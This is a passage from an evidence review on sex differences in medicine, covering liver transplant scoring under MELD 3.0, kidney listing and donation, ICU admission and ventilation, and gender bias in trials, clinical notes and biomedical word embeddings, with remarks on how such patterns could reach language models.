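Among candidates without tumours, GEMA-Na predicted outcomes slightly better than MELD 3.0. Given two patients, it ranked the one who died or deteriorated first as sicker 75% of the time, compared with 73%. Rodríguez-Perálvarez also led the development of GEMA, so a test by an unconnected team would carry more weight. *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* reports that a third score, reMELD-Na, predicted women's survival best in a German cohort. *Excluding Ascites From the GEMA‐Na Score Does Not Impact Outcome Predictions* notes that recent international guidelines recommend both GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0.

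Some people are uncomfortable with giving women extra points in MELD. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, an ethics review, observes that some adjustments to MELD seem to contradict its original purpose as a purely objective measure of disease severity. But a score that ignores sex is no more objective if it predicts women's deaths less accurately. A more serious objection is that sex is a crude proxy for muscle and body size, so a muscular woman gets the points while a frail, short man does not.

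### Whether the gap has closed in the United States

Plasencia (2025), in *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report*, compared the American waiting list in the year before MELD 3.0 with the year after it. These are the rates per 100 years that patients spent waiting:

| | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants, before | 78.7 | 92.4 | 0.85 |
| Transplants, after | 112.0 | 108.9 | 1.03 |
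| Died or became too sick, before | 19.5 | 16.9 | 1.16 |
| Died or became too sick, after | 20.6 | 17.2 | 1.20 |

Transplant rates rose for both sexes, largely because hospitals began using machines that keep donated livers working outside the body, which let surgeons accept more of them. Women's rate rose more, closing the gap in transplants. Kwong and colleagues report similar rates for 2024, at 108.8 for women and 111.8 for men. Women received 40.6% of adult liver transplants that year, up from 33.3% in 2014.

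The gap in deaths between women and men narrowed after the change, although the rates in the table make it look unchanged. Faster transplants reduce the total years people spend waiting, so the death rate per year can rise even when fewer people die. In Plasencia's report, 8.8% of the women and 7.4% of the men who were on the list at any time in the year before the change died or became too sick for a transplant, compared with 7.7% and 6.9% afterwards. The gap fell from 1.4 percentage points to 0.8. A 2024 press release from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases, *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*, reports a larger improvement within 90 days of listing, from 14.4% to 9.1% in women and from 9.9% to 7.7% in men.

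Di Napoli and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap. Before the change, 92.9% of women and 93.9% of men survived 180 days on the list, and afterwards 92.3% and 92.8% did. Survival fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap roughly halved, from 0.95 percentage points to 0.51. Their data are better evidence that a gap remains than that the new score had no effect. They also stopped following patients once those patients left the list, so removal for being too sick for surgery did not count as a death. They describe their two study periods as 443 days each, but by the dates they give, the periods last about 324 and 417 days.

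Tanaka and colleagues have the strongest design because they compared the change among women with the change among men over the same months. This largely cancels out anything that helped everyone, such as the new machines. Women's relative odds of a transplant rose by 36% when MELD 3.0 began. That gain then faded, and by September 2024 the estimated effect was 0.81, meaning that women's access relative to men's may have fallen below its starting level. The raw rates for 2024 are consistent with some fading but make a reversal that large doubtful.

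Even with equal transplant rates, women have slightly less access if they are sicker than the men. AASLD's release reports median scores at transplant of 29 for women and 26 for men among patients without exception points after the change to MELD 3.0. In Plasencia's data, candidates 150 cm or shorter received 88.5 transplants per 100 years of waiting, compared with 117.6 for those 176 cm or taller. MELD 3.0 removed most of the difference between women and men in overall transplant rates, but not the effect of body size.

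### Reaching the kidney waiting list

Kidney transplantation has no close equivalent of MELD. Dialysis can keep people alive for years, so most countries rank patients mainly by how long they have waited and how well a kidney matches them. Unequal access is more likely to arise before patients join the waiting list, when a doctor decides whether to refer a patient and a hospital decides whether to accept her. American studies have generally found that women are less likely than men to get onto the list, and that the difference after listing is smaller.

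Relying on creatinine can also delay women's referral for a kidney transplant. American patients can start to accrue waiting time once their filtration rate falls to 20 mL per minute. By the CKD-EPI equation, a 55-year-old man reaches that rate at a creatinine of about 3.5 mg/dL and a woman of the same age at about 2.7. A doctor who waited for 3.5 in both would refer the woman when her filtration rate was about 15. Laboratories that report the filtration rate beside the creatinine make this mistake easier to avoid.

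More men than women develop kidney failure, although milder kidney disease is somewhat more common in women. Close to 60% of Americans who begin treatment for kidney failure are men. Equal access would therefore produce a transplant waiting list with more men than women, so it is more useful to compare access among people who already have kidney failure. That comparison still needs to be adjusted for age, other illnesses and patients' wishes, as it did for knee replacements.

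Pregnancy can make it harder for a woman to find a compatible kidney, because she may form lasting antibodies against tissue proteins that the fetus inherited from its father. Blood transfusions and earlier transplants can have the same effect in either sex. A kidney that carries the targeted proteins would provoke an immediate immune attack, so doctors rule it out. If a patient's antibodies rule out 98% of donors, she has a 36% chance of finding no compatible kidney among the first 50 (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). A patient with no antibodies could accept the first otherwise suitable kidney.

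These women wait longer for a medical reason, so their longer waits are not in themselves a disparity. A transplant system can still make up for some of the delay. The American system gives hard-to-match patients extra priority, which rises steeply for those whose antibodies rule out nearly all donors.

### Who gives a kidney and who receives one

Women give more living-donor kidneys than they receive. In the United States, women make up roughly six in ten living donors and four in ten recipients.

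The larger number of wives than husbands among kidney donors is weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks, because more men than women have kidney failure. If 100 people in opposite-sex couples receive a kidney from their spouse and 60 of them are men, 60 of the donors must be women, even if wives and husbands are equally generous and under equal pressure to donate.

Pregnancy can also make it harder for a woman to find a compatible donor. A woman who has had children with her husband may carry antibodies against the proteins on his kidney, which rules him out as her donor, while he has had no such exposure to her proteins. Her antibodies may also rule out their children, since each child inherits half of the father's tissue type. Exchange schemes get around this by letting two incompatible couples swap donors.

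Donations from parents, brothers and sisters are a better test of whether women are under more pressure to donate, because the patient's sex doesn't determine the sex of these relatives. In many registries, mothers donate more often than fathers. Some of that difference may be medical, as doctors more often turn men down for high blood pressure or heart disease. Some may come from the wages a family would lose if the father earns more and has to take weeks off work, or from an expectation that mothers look after sick relatives. Transplant registries record who donated, but not who was asked, who volunteered or who failed the medical tests, which is the information needed to separate these explanations.

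## Differences in intensive care

Intensive care depends much more on judgment than liver allocation, which follows a published formula. An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Doctors often have only minutes to decide whether to admit a patient, how much machinery to use and whether to rule any of it out. Men make up roughly 60% of ICU patients in rich countries, although women outnumber men in old age, when critical illness is most common.

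Some of the imbalance between men and women in intensive care comes from the diseases that bring people there. *Sex differences in the ICU patient population in Australia and New Zealand* (Modra, 2025) analysed 1,616,856 ICU patients, of whom 42.3% were women. Patients recovering from heart and blood-vessel surgery accounted for more than half of the surplus of men, and without them the women's share was 45.8%. Women made up 69.7% of the patients with asthma but only 18.7% of those with a ruptured aortic aneurysm. However, if surgeons operate on too few women, too few will reach the ICU after surgery, even if ICU doctors treat men and women alike.

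### Who gets a bed

*Gender differences in the provision of intensive care* (Todorov, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) covers 450,948 adults with heart disease or neurovascular disease (such as stroke) in Swiss hospitals between 2012 and 2016. About 17% were admitted to an ICU. Women were less likely to be admitted than men, although the women in intensive care were more severely ill. Among patients over 65, women's odds of admission were 0.94 times men's (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). Among patients under 45, the odds were about equal (1.03 times men's), but the women were sicker, so Todorov and colleagues concluded that doctors underuse intensive care most in young women.

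In *Yentl syndrome and the ICU*, an editorial on the study, Helms, De Jong and Einav (2021) thought the study's finding might be a false alarm. (The cardiologist Bernadine Healy coined "Yentl syndrome" in 1991 for doctors treating women with heart disease less aggressively than men.) Their most serious objection is that hospitals recorded the severity score, SAPS II, only for patients who reached an ICU, so nobody knows how ill the women on ordinary wards were. SAPS II combines a patient's age with measurements such as blood pressure and a few earlier illnesses. The records also lacked most long-term illnesses, which can affect whether intensive care would help.

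Women in the ICU may be sicker on average than men because doctors require more severe illness before admitting a woman, or because doctors apply the same threshold to everyone and women arrive at hospital older and in worse condition. The median age in the Swiss study was 75 for women and 68 for men, and that difference alone adds 4 points to a SAPS II score. Age is a poor explanation for the findings in women under 45, which are the study's best evidence that women face a higher threshold.

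Other countries don't show the same pattern. Modra found that women entering ICUs in Australia and New Zealand were younger and less ill than the men, which by the same reasoning would suggest a lower admission threshold for women. She also describes two Canadian studies with conflicting results. One found that women over 50 were less likely to be admitted after adjustment for diagnosis and other illnesses, and the other attributed men's higher admission rate to more critical illness among men.

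The gap is wider after cardiac arrest. University of Basel's *Women at a disadvantage after cardiac arrest* reports that Swiss women were 18% less likely than men to be admitted to an ICU, in a study of 41,733 patients from 2008 to 2022. Medical Brief puts the admission rates at about 46% for women and 55% for men, a ratio of 0.82, so the 18% appears to be the raw gap, not adjusted for the women being older and more severely ill.

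Some of women's disadvantage arises before any doctor is involved. *Sex and gender differences in intensive care medicine* (Merdji, Long and colleagues, 2023), the review that Schaefer and Roberts cite for intensive care, reports that women in cardiac arrest are less likely than men to have a heart rhythm that an electric shock can correct. They are also more likely to collapse at home and less likely to collapse in front of a witness. Bystanders are less likely to attempt resuscitation on a woman, even in public, and in an American survey people mentioned fear of being accused of sexual assault as a reason.

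### Written emergencies with the patient's sex changed

Experiments can test directly for a higher threshold. In *The influence of gender on ICU admittance*, Larsson, Zettersten and colleagues (2015) sent eight cases to doctors at fifteen Swedish hospitals, and 1,426 replied. The researchers had altered real cases so that doctors would disagree about them. Each case had two versions that differed only in the patient's gender, and doctors read one or the other depending on whether their birthday fell on an odd or even date.

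More doctors recommended intensive care for the woman in four of the eight cases and for the man in the other four. The widest gap was 53.3% for the man against 48.9% for the woman, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On average, the recommendation rate was 0.6 percentage points higher for men. The doctor's specialty mattered much more. In one case, 80% of anaesthetists and intensive care doctors would have admitted the patient, compared with 60% of other doctors.

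Zettersten, Jäderling and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of patient sex on intensive care unit admission*, posted the most contentious of those cases on the website of the European society for intensive care and received 1,004 responses from 75 countries. Of the people who read about "John", 70.1% would have admitted him, compared with 68.3% of those who read about an otherwise identical "Jane". Allowing for chance, the result is compatible with anything from a 4-point advantage for Jane to an 8-point advantage for John. This rules out a gap close to the 34 points in the knee experiment, but not a small one.

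Both surveys had weak samples. Only about 30% of the Swedish doctors responded, and anyone who found the international survey could answer it. Written cases also skip the stage at which someone on a ward notices that a patient is deteriorating and calls for help. Women may lose time at that stage, in which case even an unbiased intensive care doctor would see them later. Merdji and colleagues describe a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which emergency staff completed the recommended first-hour treatment 38% more often for men. Men also received antibiotics 34% faster, measured by median time.

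### Ventilators and dialysis

In the ICU, women usually receive less support from machines than men. *Sex Differences in Treatment of Adult Intensive Care Patients* (Modra, Higgins and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies with 545,538 patients. Women's odds of invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe, were 0.83 times men's, and their odds of renal replacement therapy, mainly dialysis, were 0.79 times men's. Women's ICU stays were 0.24 days (about six hours) shorter, but they spent as long in hospital and, if ventilated, as long on the ventilator. Sixteen of the 21 studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and results varied a lot between studies. The gaps persisted after adjustment for severity and after exclusion of the weakest studies.

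A later study by the same group, *Sex Differences in Vital Organ Support Provided to ICU Patients* (Modra, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), found a wider gap in 699,535 admissions from a registry that covers 90% of ICUs in Australia and New Zealand. After adjustment for severity, diagnosis, hospital, year and any existing limit on treatment, women's odds of invasive ventilation were 0.64 times men's. Doctors ventilated 37.3% of men in the registry between 2018 and 2022, so the ratio corresponds to about 28% of comparable women. Women were also less likely to receive each of the other kinds of support studied, except machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body.

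The gap in ventilation is smaller in Sweden. *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes* (Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) covers 303,875 patients from all 81 Swedish ICUs. Doctors ventilated 31.4% of the women and 36.1% of the men, and after adjustment for age and severity, women's odds of ventilation were 0.86 times men's. The gap was not significant among patients with pneumonia or sepsis, and women with acute brain injury were slightly more likely than men to be on a ventilator (odds ratio 1.09). *Sex differences in the use of mechanical ventilation*, a study of 963 neurological patients at one unit, found no difference in breathing support.

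The largest difference in the opposite direction is among immunocompromised patients, whose weakened immune systems leave them open to infection. Mehta, Azoulay and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-based differences in ICU management and outcomes of immunocompromised patients*, studied 922 men and 614 women in 16 countries whose lungs were not supplying enough oxygen. Doctors ventilated similar proportions of men and women, but the men had slightly worse organ failure on their first day. After adjustment, women were ventilated at 1.19 times the men's rate (1.05 to 1.36). Death rates were similar in the ICU, in hospital and at 90 days.

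The gap may narrow when patients share one obvious reason for a ventilator. The Swedish data only partly support this, because women with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs, were still less likely than men to be put on one (0.84).

### Reasons for doing less

A ventilator can save a life, but it usually requires sedation and can cause infection, muscle wasting and lung damage. Ventilating fewer women is worse care only if the women who went without would have benefited from a ventilator and wanted one.

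Severity scores are a poor guide to who would have benefited. Several of them, like the original MELD score, use creatinine without adjusting for sex, so they can understate women's illness. Hägglöf and colleagues point out that this would make the Swedish treatment gap larger than it appears, since women with the same score as men would be sicker and should have received more support. The same error would make the effect Mehta and colleagues found smaller than it appears. They adjusted with SOFA, an organ failure score that includes creatinine, so part of the 1.19 may come from SOFA understating women's illness.

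But frailty, a general loss of strength and resilience, could justify part of the gap in treatment. In *Sex-Specific Outcome Disparities in Very Old Patients Admitted to Intensive Care Medicine*, Wernly, Bruno and colleagues classed 49% of the women and 38% of the men as frail among 7,555 ICU patients with an average age of about 83. Frail patients are less likely to recover from weeks on a ventilator, so a doctor could be right to choose gentler treatment for a frail woman. Because the large registries mostly don't record frailty, her case would still add to the unexplained gap.

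Doctors also agree with some patients in advance to limit treatment, for example by ruling out ventilation or resuscitation. *Timing matters* (Amacher, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) examined 654,660 ICU stays in Switzerland. Limits were in place at admission for 12.0% of women and 8.6% of men. After adjustment for age, severity, diagnosis and type of hospital, women's odds of having limits at admission were 1.26 times men's, and 1.45 times among patients with injuries. For limits added later in the stay or at discharge, the ratio was only 1.10.

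Among patients with limits on treatment, the recorded reason was more often the patient's own wishes for women and a medical judgment for men. Amacher and colleagues suggest that women may plan ahead more and expect less from intensive care, in which case the limits would be good care because they follow the patients' wishes. But the gap between women and men was widest when doctors knew least about how the patient would respond, which is when assumptions about old women would have the most influence. A limit set at admission could come from a woman's written directive or from a doctor's private judgment that she is too fragile. Amacher and colleagues cannot separate the two because they had no record of frailty or of what directives contained.

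Adjusting for treatment limits removes the effects of both patients' wishes and doctors' prejudices, so it matters who set the limits. Modra cites a study in which clinicians set the vast majority of limits based on their own estimate of whether treatment would help.

Limits on treatment cannot explain most of the gap in Australia and New Zealand, though. About 9% of women and 8% of men there had such a limit before admission, and the odds ratio of 0.64 is already adjusted for this difference. Frailty and unrecorded wishes could explain more, but nobody has measured how much.

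### When the same breath is too large

Doctors can also harm women by giving them the same treatment as men. In a patient with ARDS, each breath from a ventilator has to fit the lungs, because too large a breath overstretches the parts that still work. Lung size depends on height and sex, and hardly at all on body fat. Doctors therefore calculate a predicted body weight in kilograms, with height in centimetres:

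Women: 45.5 + 0.91 × (height − 152.4)

Men: 50 + 0.91 × (height − 152.4)

The target is about 6 mL of air per kilogram of predicted weight. Suppose a busy unit leaves every ventilator at a default of 500 mL.

| | Woman, 160 cm | Man, 178 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted body weight | 52 kg | 73 kg |
| Default breath of 500 mL | 9.5 mL per kg | 6.8 mL per kg |
| Breath that meets the target | about 315 mL | about 440 mL |

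The man's breath is slightly too large, and the woman's is more than 50% larger than it should be. In a 2000 trial by the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, 31% of patients given breaths of about 6 mL per kg died, compared with 40% of those given about 12. The woman's 9.5 mL per kg lies between the two, so the trial does not give her exact risk, but it gives good reason to expect harm.

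Of the 21 kg difference between their predicted weights, about 16 kg comes from the 18 cm difference in height and 4.5 kg from sex. A man of 160 cm would also be at risk, because the same default setting would give him 8.8 mL per kg. Women are at greater risk as a group mainly because more of them are short.

Doctors make this mistake with real patients. Merdji and colleagues report that in a large international study of ARDS, a higher proportion of women than men received breaths outside the protective range, and the pressure in their lungs was higher as a result. Another study found that short patients with lung injury from sepsis were less likely to get protective settings. Staff often estimate height by eye and get it wrong, particularly for short people. If they estimated that the woman in the example was 170 cm tall and aimed for 6 mL per kg, she would receive 7 mL per kg.

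A registry that counts who received a ventilator would not detect this bias, because the woman and the man in the example would both count as treated.

### What the death rates imply

In a registry study, Modra and colleagues found that among patients who received no organ support, women's adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 0.82 times men's. The ratio was 1.01 among patients who received support and 0.94 over all patients. If doctors were withholding ventilators from women who needed them, women without support should have died more often than similar men, not less. The researchers concluded that women's more conservative treatment may not have harmed them.

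Hägglöf and colleagues found that a slightly higher share of the Swedish men than of the women died within 30 days (20.6% against 19.5%), but that women had slightly higher odds of death after adjustment for age and severity. The results differed greatly between illnesses.

| Patients | Women's adjusted odds of death relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand, all | 0.94 |
| Sweden, all | 1.03 |
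| Sweden, cardiac arrest | 1.42 |
| Sweden, sepsis | 1.16 |
| Sweden, acute brain injury | 0.91 |
| Sweden, bacterial pneumonia | 0.82 |
| Sweden, ARDS | 0.77 |

The two overall ratios are close in absolute terms. At local death rates, they amount to about half a percentage point fewer deaths among women in Australia and New Zealand, and half a point more in Sweden. The Swedish study did not adjust for limits on treatment, which could account for its small excess of deaths among women. An earlier meta-analysis by Modra's group found a larger excess, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.25 for death by ICU discharge, according to MIMS's *Women have more severe disease, greater mortality than men in ICU*, but the difference was not significant after excluding studies with a high risk of bias.

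Swedish data by age are also evidence against a simple link between less ventilation and more deaths. Women's odds of death relative to men's were lowest at age 23 (0.81) and highest at 66 (1.07), while the gap in ventilation barely changed with age. If less ventilation were causing more deaths among women, the ventilation gap should have been wider at the ages where their relative odds of death were higher.

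Women could be undertreated and still die at the same rate as men if they are naturally more likely to survive. Data from COVID-19 patients make such an advantage plausible. Male sex predicted admission to intensive care, ventilation or death even after adjustment for symptoms, earlier illnesses and blood tests, while measures of gender did not. Among 551 ICU patients with the disease, 39% of the men and 27% of the women died. Suppose that, with identical treatment, women's odds of death across all illnesses would be 0.85 times men's. The ratio of 0.94 in Australia and New Zealand would then mean that some women died because of unequal treatment. The true ratio under identical treatment is unknown and probably differs between illnesses.

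Wernly and colleagues compared very old men and women in intensive care. When they matched patients on their condition at admission, 30-day mortality was 3.3 percentage points higher in the men. When they also matched patients on treatment in the ICU, men's odds of death were still 1.15 times women's. Differences in treatment therefore don't seem to explain why the women did better, at least among people who had already reached intensive care.

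The evidence that women are at a disadvantage is strongest for cardiac arrest. In the Swiss study, women's adjusted risk of dying in the ICU was 19% higher than men's after an arrest outside hospital, but after an arrest in hospital it was 3% higher, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that much of the harm occurs before the ambulance arrives, although women's different heart rhythms may also contribute. Doctors also have less evidence on how to treat women after an arrest. Modra found that the share of women in Australian and New Zealand cardiac arrest trials was 5.5 percentage points lower than among eligible patients.

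On balance, the mortality data make it unlikely that lower use of ventilators and dialysis causes many deaths among women in intensive care. It is at least as likely that doctors ventilate some men who would have done as well without it. The data don't cover women who never reached an ICU, or how well survivors recover. A language model that recommended ventilation less often for women than for equally ill men would be repeating a real pattern in care, but that alone would not make its advice worse for women.

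## What journals, textbooks and clinical notes say about men and women

Unequal care can reach a language model only through what people write, and their writing could carry it in four ways. Researchers may have studied too few women, so that findings about "patients" are mostly about men. Doctors and researchers may describe women in stereotyped terms. Doctors may record an unequal decision as if it were the right one. Authors may repeat a rule, such as a formula or a dose, that later turns out to disadvantage one sex.

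### Who takes part in the studies

Rivera, Magalong and colleagues (2025), in *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023*, reviewed 1,079 trials of heart and metabolic disease with 1.4 million participants, of whom 41.0% were women. Women made up 58.1% of participants in obesity trials but only 22.1% in trials of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one). Women's overall share did not change significantly over the period.

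Heart trials under-represent women more often than drug trials overall, though. Zaaijer and Groen (2026), in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, examined the trials behind drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2015 and 2023. For each of 191 groups of participants, they compared women's share of the group with women's share of the people who have the disease. The two matched in 43.5% of groups, women were over-represented in 23%, and men in 33.5%. A match means only that chance could explain the difference, so small trials match more easily than large ones. Ten of the 12 groups for cancers that affect both sexes matched, while 8 of the 11 for heart disease had too few women.

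Agmon, Gillis and colleagues, in *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, did something similar for 16,772 trial abstracts, using an Israeli health provider's records to estimate who has each disease. They were interested in language models, and then trained word embeddings on abstracts, giving more weight to trials with more women.

| Condition | Women among patients | Women among trial participants | Source |
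|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 34% | 22% | Rivera and colleagues |
| Liver cirrhosis | 51% | 30% | Agmon and colleagues |
| Plaque psoriasis | 54% | 30% | Zaaijer and Groen |
| Complicated urinary tract infection | 76% | 50% | Zaaijer and Groen |
| Migraine | 69% | 84–89% | Zaaijer and Groen |
| Osteoporosis | 82% | 100% | Zaaijer and Groen |
| Fibromyalgia | 56% | 92% | Agmon and colleagues |

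Men are underrepresented in the last three rows. The two osteoporosis trials enrolled no men, although men are about 18% of people with the disease. The "women among patients" column is uncertain because it counts only diagnosed patients. If doctors miss a disease in women, a trial can match the recorded share and still include too few women.

Published text often doesn't make the sex of participants clear. Cochrane is an organization whose systematic reviews inform many clinical guidelines. *Consideration of sex and gender in Cochrane reviews of interventions* examined 97 of its reviews on preventing infections caught during health care. Of these, 78 gave no information about participants' sex, and the other 19 gave unclear information. *Sex/gender reporting and analysis in Campbell and Cochrane systematic reviews* found that only about 15% of Cochrane reviews mentioned sex or gender in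 the discussion section.

Reporting results separately for women matters more for a language model than the enrolment figures do. Suppose a drug prevents 4 deaths per 100 men and 1 per 100 women. In a trial with 22% women, it would prevent about 3.3 deaths per 100 patients. If women's share rose to 34%, matching their share of people with the disease, the figure would fall only to 3.0, still three times the true benefit for women. A model trained on either abstract would learn a rule about "patients" that is wrong for women. To correct it, researchers would have to publish a separate result for women, which requires enough women in the trial.

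Case reports nearly always give the patient's sex. In *Gender bias in clinical case reports*, Allotey, Allotey-Reidpath and Reidpath (2017) found that women were 45% of the patients in 2,582 reports published by five leading medical journals between 2011 and 2016. *Sex and Gender Bias in Covid-19 Clinical Case Reports* points out that doctors choose cases for novelty or teaching value, so no single report is representative, but a large collection should still resemble the patients who have the disease. The five-point shortfall from half is much smaller than the shortfall in trials of acute coronary syndrome, and the choice of diseases may explain some of it.

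### An early published stereotype

William Osler, one of the most influential physicians of his time, taught graduate students at Johns Hopkins Hospital that some chest pain only imitates heart disease. He called it "pseudo-angina" in *Lectures on Angina Pectoris and Allied States*, first printed in a New York medical journal in 1896. In the book version, *Angina Pectoris and Allied States*, he wrote, "Pseudo-angina is an affection of women," and described most of the patients as hysterical or neurasthenic (the term then used for nervous exhaustion).

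Osler described a 38-year-old woman whose pain began after exertion and spread up her neck and down her arms. During attacks she turned grey and cold and sweated. Her symptoms were close to a textbook description of angina, and Osler noted that she did not seem neurotic, but he still judged that she probably had pseudo-angina. He had seen only one woman with what he considered true angina, which gave him a reason to classify the next woman's pain as false. Each such classification kept the count of women with true angina low.

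In *'Even the test mice are male!'*, Montague (2026), a doctor writing for BBC Science Focus, links these lectures to women whose chest pain doctors still mistake for anxiety. Montague says that Osler interpreted the same symptoms as angina in men and usually as pseudo-angina in women. But eight of Osler's 20 patients with pseudo-angina were men, and he called one of them "very high-strung" too. All 20 were still alive, whereas 15 of his patients with true angina had died, so his distinction may have had some value, although the pseudo-angina patients were also younger. Osler also quoted a colleague, Balfour, who thought the term "a mark of ignorance".

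Osler's lectures are evidence that a respected author put the stereotype into print, along with an objection to it, but they don't show how common the stereotype was then or is now. No one seems to have counted how often current textbooks describe women's chest pain this way, so the claim that textbooks pass on this stereotype rests on examples.

### Emotion words in intensive care notes

*Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) is the largest measurement of how staff describe patients. It covers 1.85 million notes, about 502 million words, that staff at a Boston hospital wrote about critical care patients between 2001 and 2012. A program calculated the percentage of words in each note that belonged to lists such as "negative emotion" or "body". Markowitz compared notes about men and women, adjusting for ethnicity, diagnosis, the individual patient and hospital stay, and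 the person who wrote the note.

| Share of words in a note | About men | About women |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion ("brave", "safe") | 2.13% | 2.15% |
| Negative emotion ("bad", "weak") | 1.39% | 1.41% |
| Body ("spine", "stomach") | 1.90% | 1.86% |
| Reasoning through a problem ("perhaps", "determine") | 4.63% | 4.67% |

Markowitz concluded that physicians focus more on women's emotions and men's bodies. The differences are tiny, but statistically significant because the collection is enormous. The average note has 271 words, so notes about women contain roughly one extra emotion word for every nine notes, and one fewer body word. Patients' gender and ethnicity together explained less than 0.1% of the variation in each measure. Markowitz acknowledges that the effects are small but argues that everyday bias is usually subtle and adds up.

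The word lists also ignore context. "Pain" counts as a negative emotion, so a nurse who carefully records a woman's pain raises the score. "Lead" counts as a reasoning word, even when it means one of the electrical views of the heart in a heart tracing. Nurses and other staff wrote many of the notes, so the results don't describe physicians alone.

Even a perfect count would not show whether the difference is bias, since staff may have been reflecting how patients expressed themselves. Markowitz says this would still be bias, as physicians are supposed to be detached. That seems too strong, because an accurate note that a patient was crying can help the next doctor.

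The notes also covered similar subjects. Of the 50 most frequent content words in notes about men, 48 were also among the 50 most frequent in notes about women. This is only weak evidence that staff treated men and women alike, because words for ventilation could easily be on both lists even if doctors ventilated 37% of men and 28% of comparable women, as they did in Australia and New Zealand.

Differences by ethnicity were larger. The word "pain" appeared in 22.7% of notes about White patients and 14.7% of notes about Asian patients. The review *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* cites a study in which notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing stigmatizing language or wording that questioned the patient's account. Markowitz mentions an earlier study of 600 cases in which doctors expressed more judgment or doubt about Black patients than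 White ones, but no more about women than men.

The notes describe women slightly differently from men, but the average difference is probably too small to have much effect on a model that predicts the next word. A stronger pattern could exist in particular groups, such as women with unexplained chest pain, and an average over all critical care patients would hide it.

### Sixty years of titles and abstracts

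Word embeddings depend on the contexts in which words appear, so they can be used to measure how a body of text uses those words. For *Quantifying 60 Years of Gender Bias in Biomedical Research with Word Embeddings*, Rios, Joshi and Shin (2020) divided 26 million titles and abstracts published between 1960 and 2020 by decade and trained separate embeddings on each decade.

One of their tests takes gendered words such as "he" and "mother" and measures how much closer each lies to career words than to family words. The score is the average for the male words minus the average for the female words, divided by the standard deviation across all the gendered words. A score of 0 means the two groups have the same average, and a score of 1 means the male words lean towards careers by one standard deviation more than the female words do.

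The career score was above 1.5 in the 1990s but had fallen almost to zero by the 2010s. The association of male words with science and strength also weakened over the decades, but the association of men with intelligence and women with appearance grew sharply in the 1990s and 2000s. Contrary to the stereotype, words about mathematics were closer to female words than to male ones.

For mental disorders, Rios and colleagues ranked 222 words from the DSM by their closeness to the average male word, and again by their closeness to the average female word. The two rankings correlated at between 0.90 and 0.94 in every decade, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They write in their summary that many medical conditions are as biased today as they were 60 years ago, which is fair, but the bias in these words as a whole was small throughout. The correlation for occupations rose from 0.83 in the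 1960s to 0.94 in the 1990s. Some of that improvement may come from the embeddings themselves, because scores tended to be better in decades whose embeddings were better in general.

The results for individual words were more mixed. Words about addiction, such as "nicotine" and "gambling", leaned male, while "anorexia" and "dysmorphic" (from body dysmorphic disorder) leaned female. These links may be accurate, since men do have more addictions and women more eating disorders. The link between "hysteria" and women is harder to defend, because the word was among the ten most female-leaning disorder words in the 2010s even though doctors had largely abandoned the diagnosis during the twentieth century.

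Rios and colleagues could not tell whether authors still associated hysteria with women or were writing about the history of a biased diagnosis. A word's embedding reflects the words that appear near it, and a historian who criticizes the idea of female hysteria uses much the same words as a doctor who believes in it.

The position of any single word in these rankings may also be unreliable, since the same method ranked "priest" and "fisherman" as the two most female-leaning occupations of the 2010s. In *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2022) report that the two sets of clinical embeddings they tested linked some diseases to one gender in ways that conflict with the medical literature. A link in an embedding therefore doesn't prove that authors made the corresponding claim.

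### Decisions without reasons

Veenhuizen and O'Malley's review found that medical records contain different decisions for men and women. In one included study, women with commercial insurance had 0.69 times men's odds of getting a prescription for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, from a cardiologist (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74). In such a study, an undertreated woman's record has no statin prescription, but nothing in it identifies her as undertreated.

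Another study in the review covered medicine side effects reported by health professionals. There were more reports about women than about men, and they were less serious. "Feeling hot" was among the most common entries for women, and "death" was among the most common for men. A model trained on these reports could associate women with minor complaints. The reports may reflect a real difference in side effects, or professionals may record men's reactions only when they are severe.

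Most of this evidence concerns prescriptions, procedures and other structured entries rather than written text. To show that text carries unequal decisions, researchers would need to read notes about comparable men and women and count how often doctors recorded a decision and how often they gave a reason, such as frailty or refusal. No large-scale count of this kind appears to exist. Notes plausibly contain the same inequalities as structured records, since doctors usually write down what they prescribe, but researchers have measured the decisions much better than the wording.

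### Rules that later changed

Authors can also disadvantage women by copying a rule accurately. The MELD formulas that the United States used from 2002 to 2023 had no term for sex, and papers have printed them for more than two decades. If the same number of papers each year since 2002 had printed the formula then in use, about six in seven of those papers would contain a formula without a sex term.

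Drug doses raise the same problem. Women clear the sleeping pill zolpidem more slowly than men do, so it can leave women unfit to drive the next morning. Zaaijer and Groen describe how the FDA lowered the recommended dose for women roughly two decades after approving the drug, from 10 mg to 5 mg for ordinary tablets. Many papers and textbooks from before the change give 10 mg for everyone, which was the official dose at the time.

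A model trained on these texts might repeat the old formula or dose, particularly if it doesn't look up current guidance. This is an inference from how training works, and neither example comes from a test of a model. But newer texts may have a greater effect than their number suggests, since authors who introduce MELD 3.0 or the lower dose of zolpidem usually explain what was wrong before.

### Criticism in journals, silence in notes

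Researchers who report a disparity, such as women being less likely than men to receive a treatment, usually call for doctors to correct it. A model trained on their papers can learn both that women get less treatment and that experts think they should get more. Which of these affects its answer probably depends on whether it is asked to predict what a doctor did or to say what a doctor should do.

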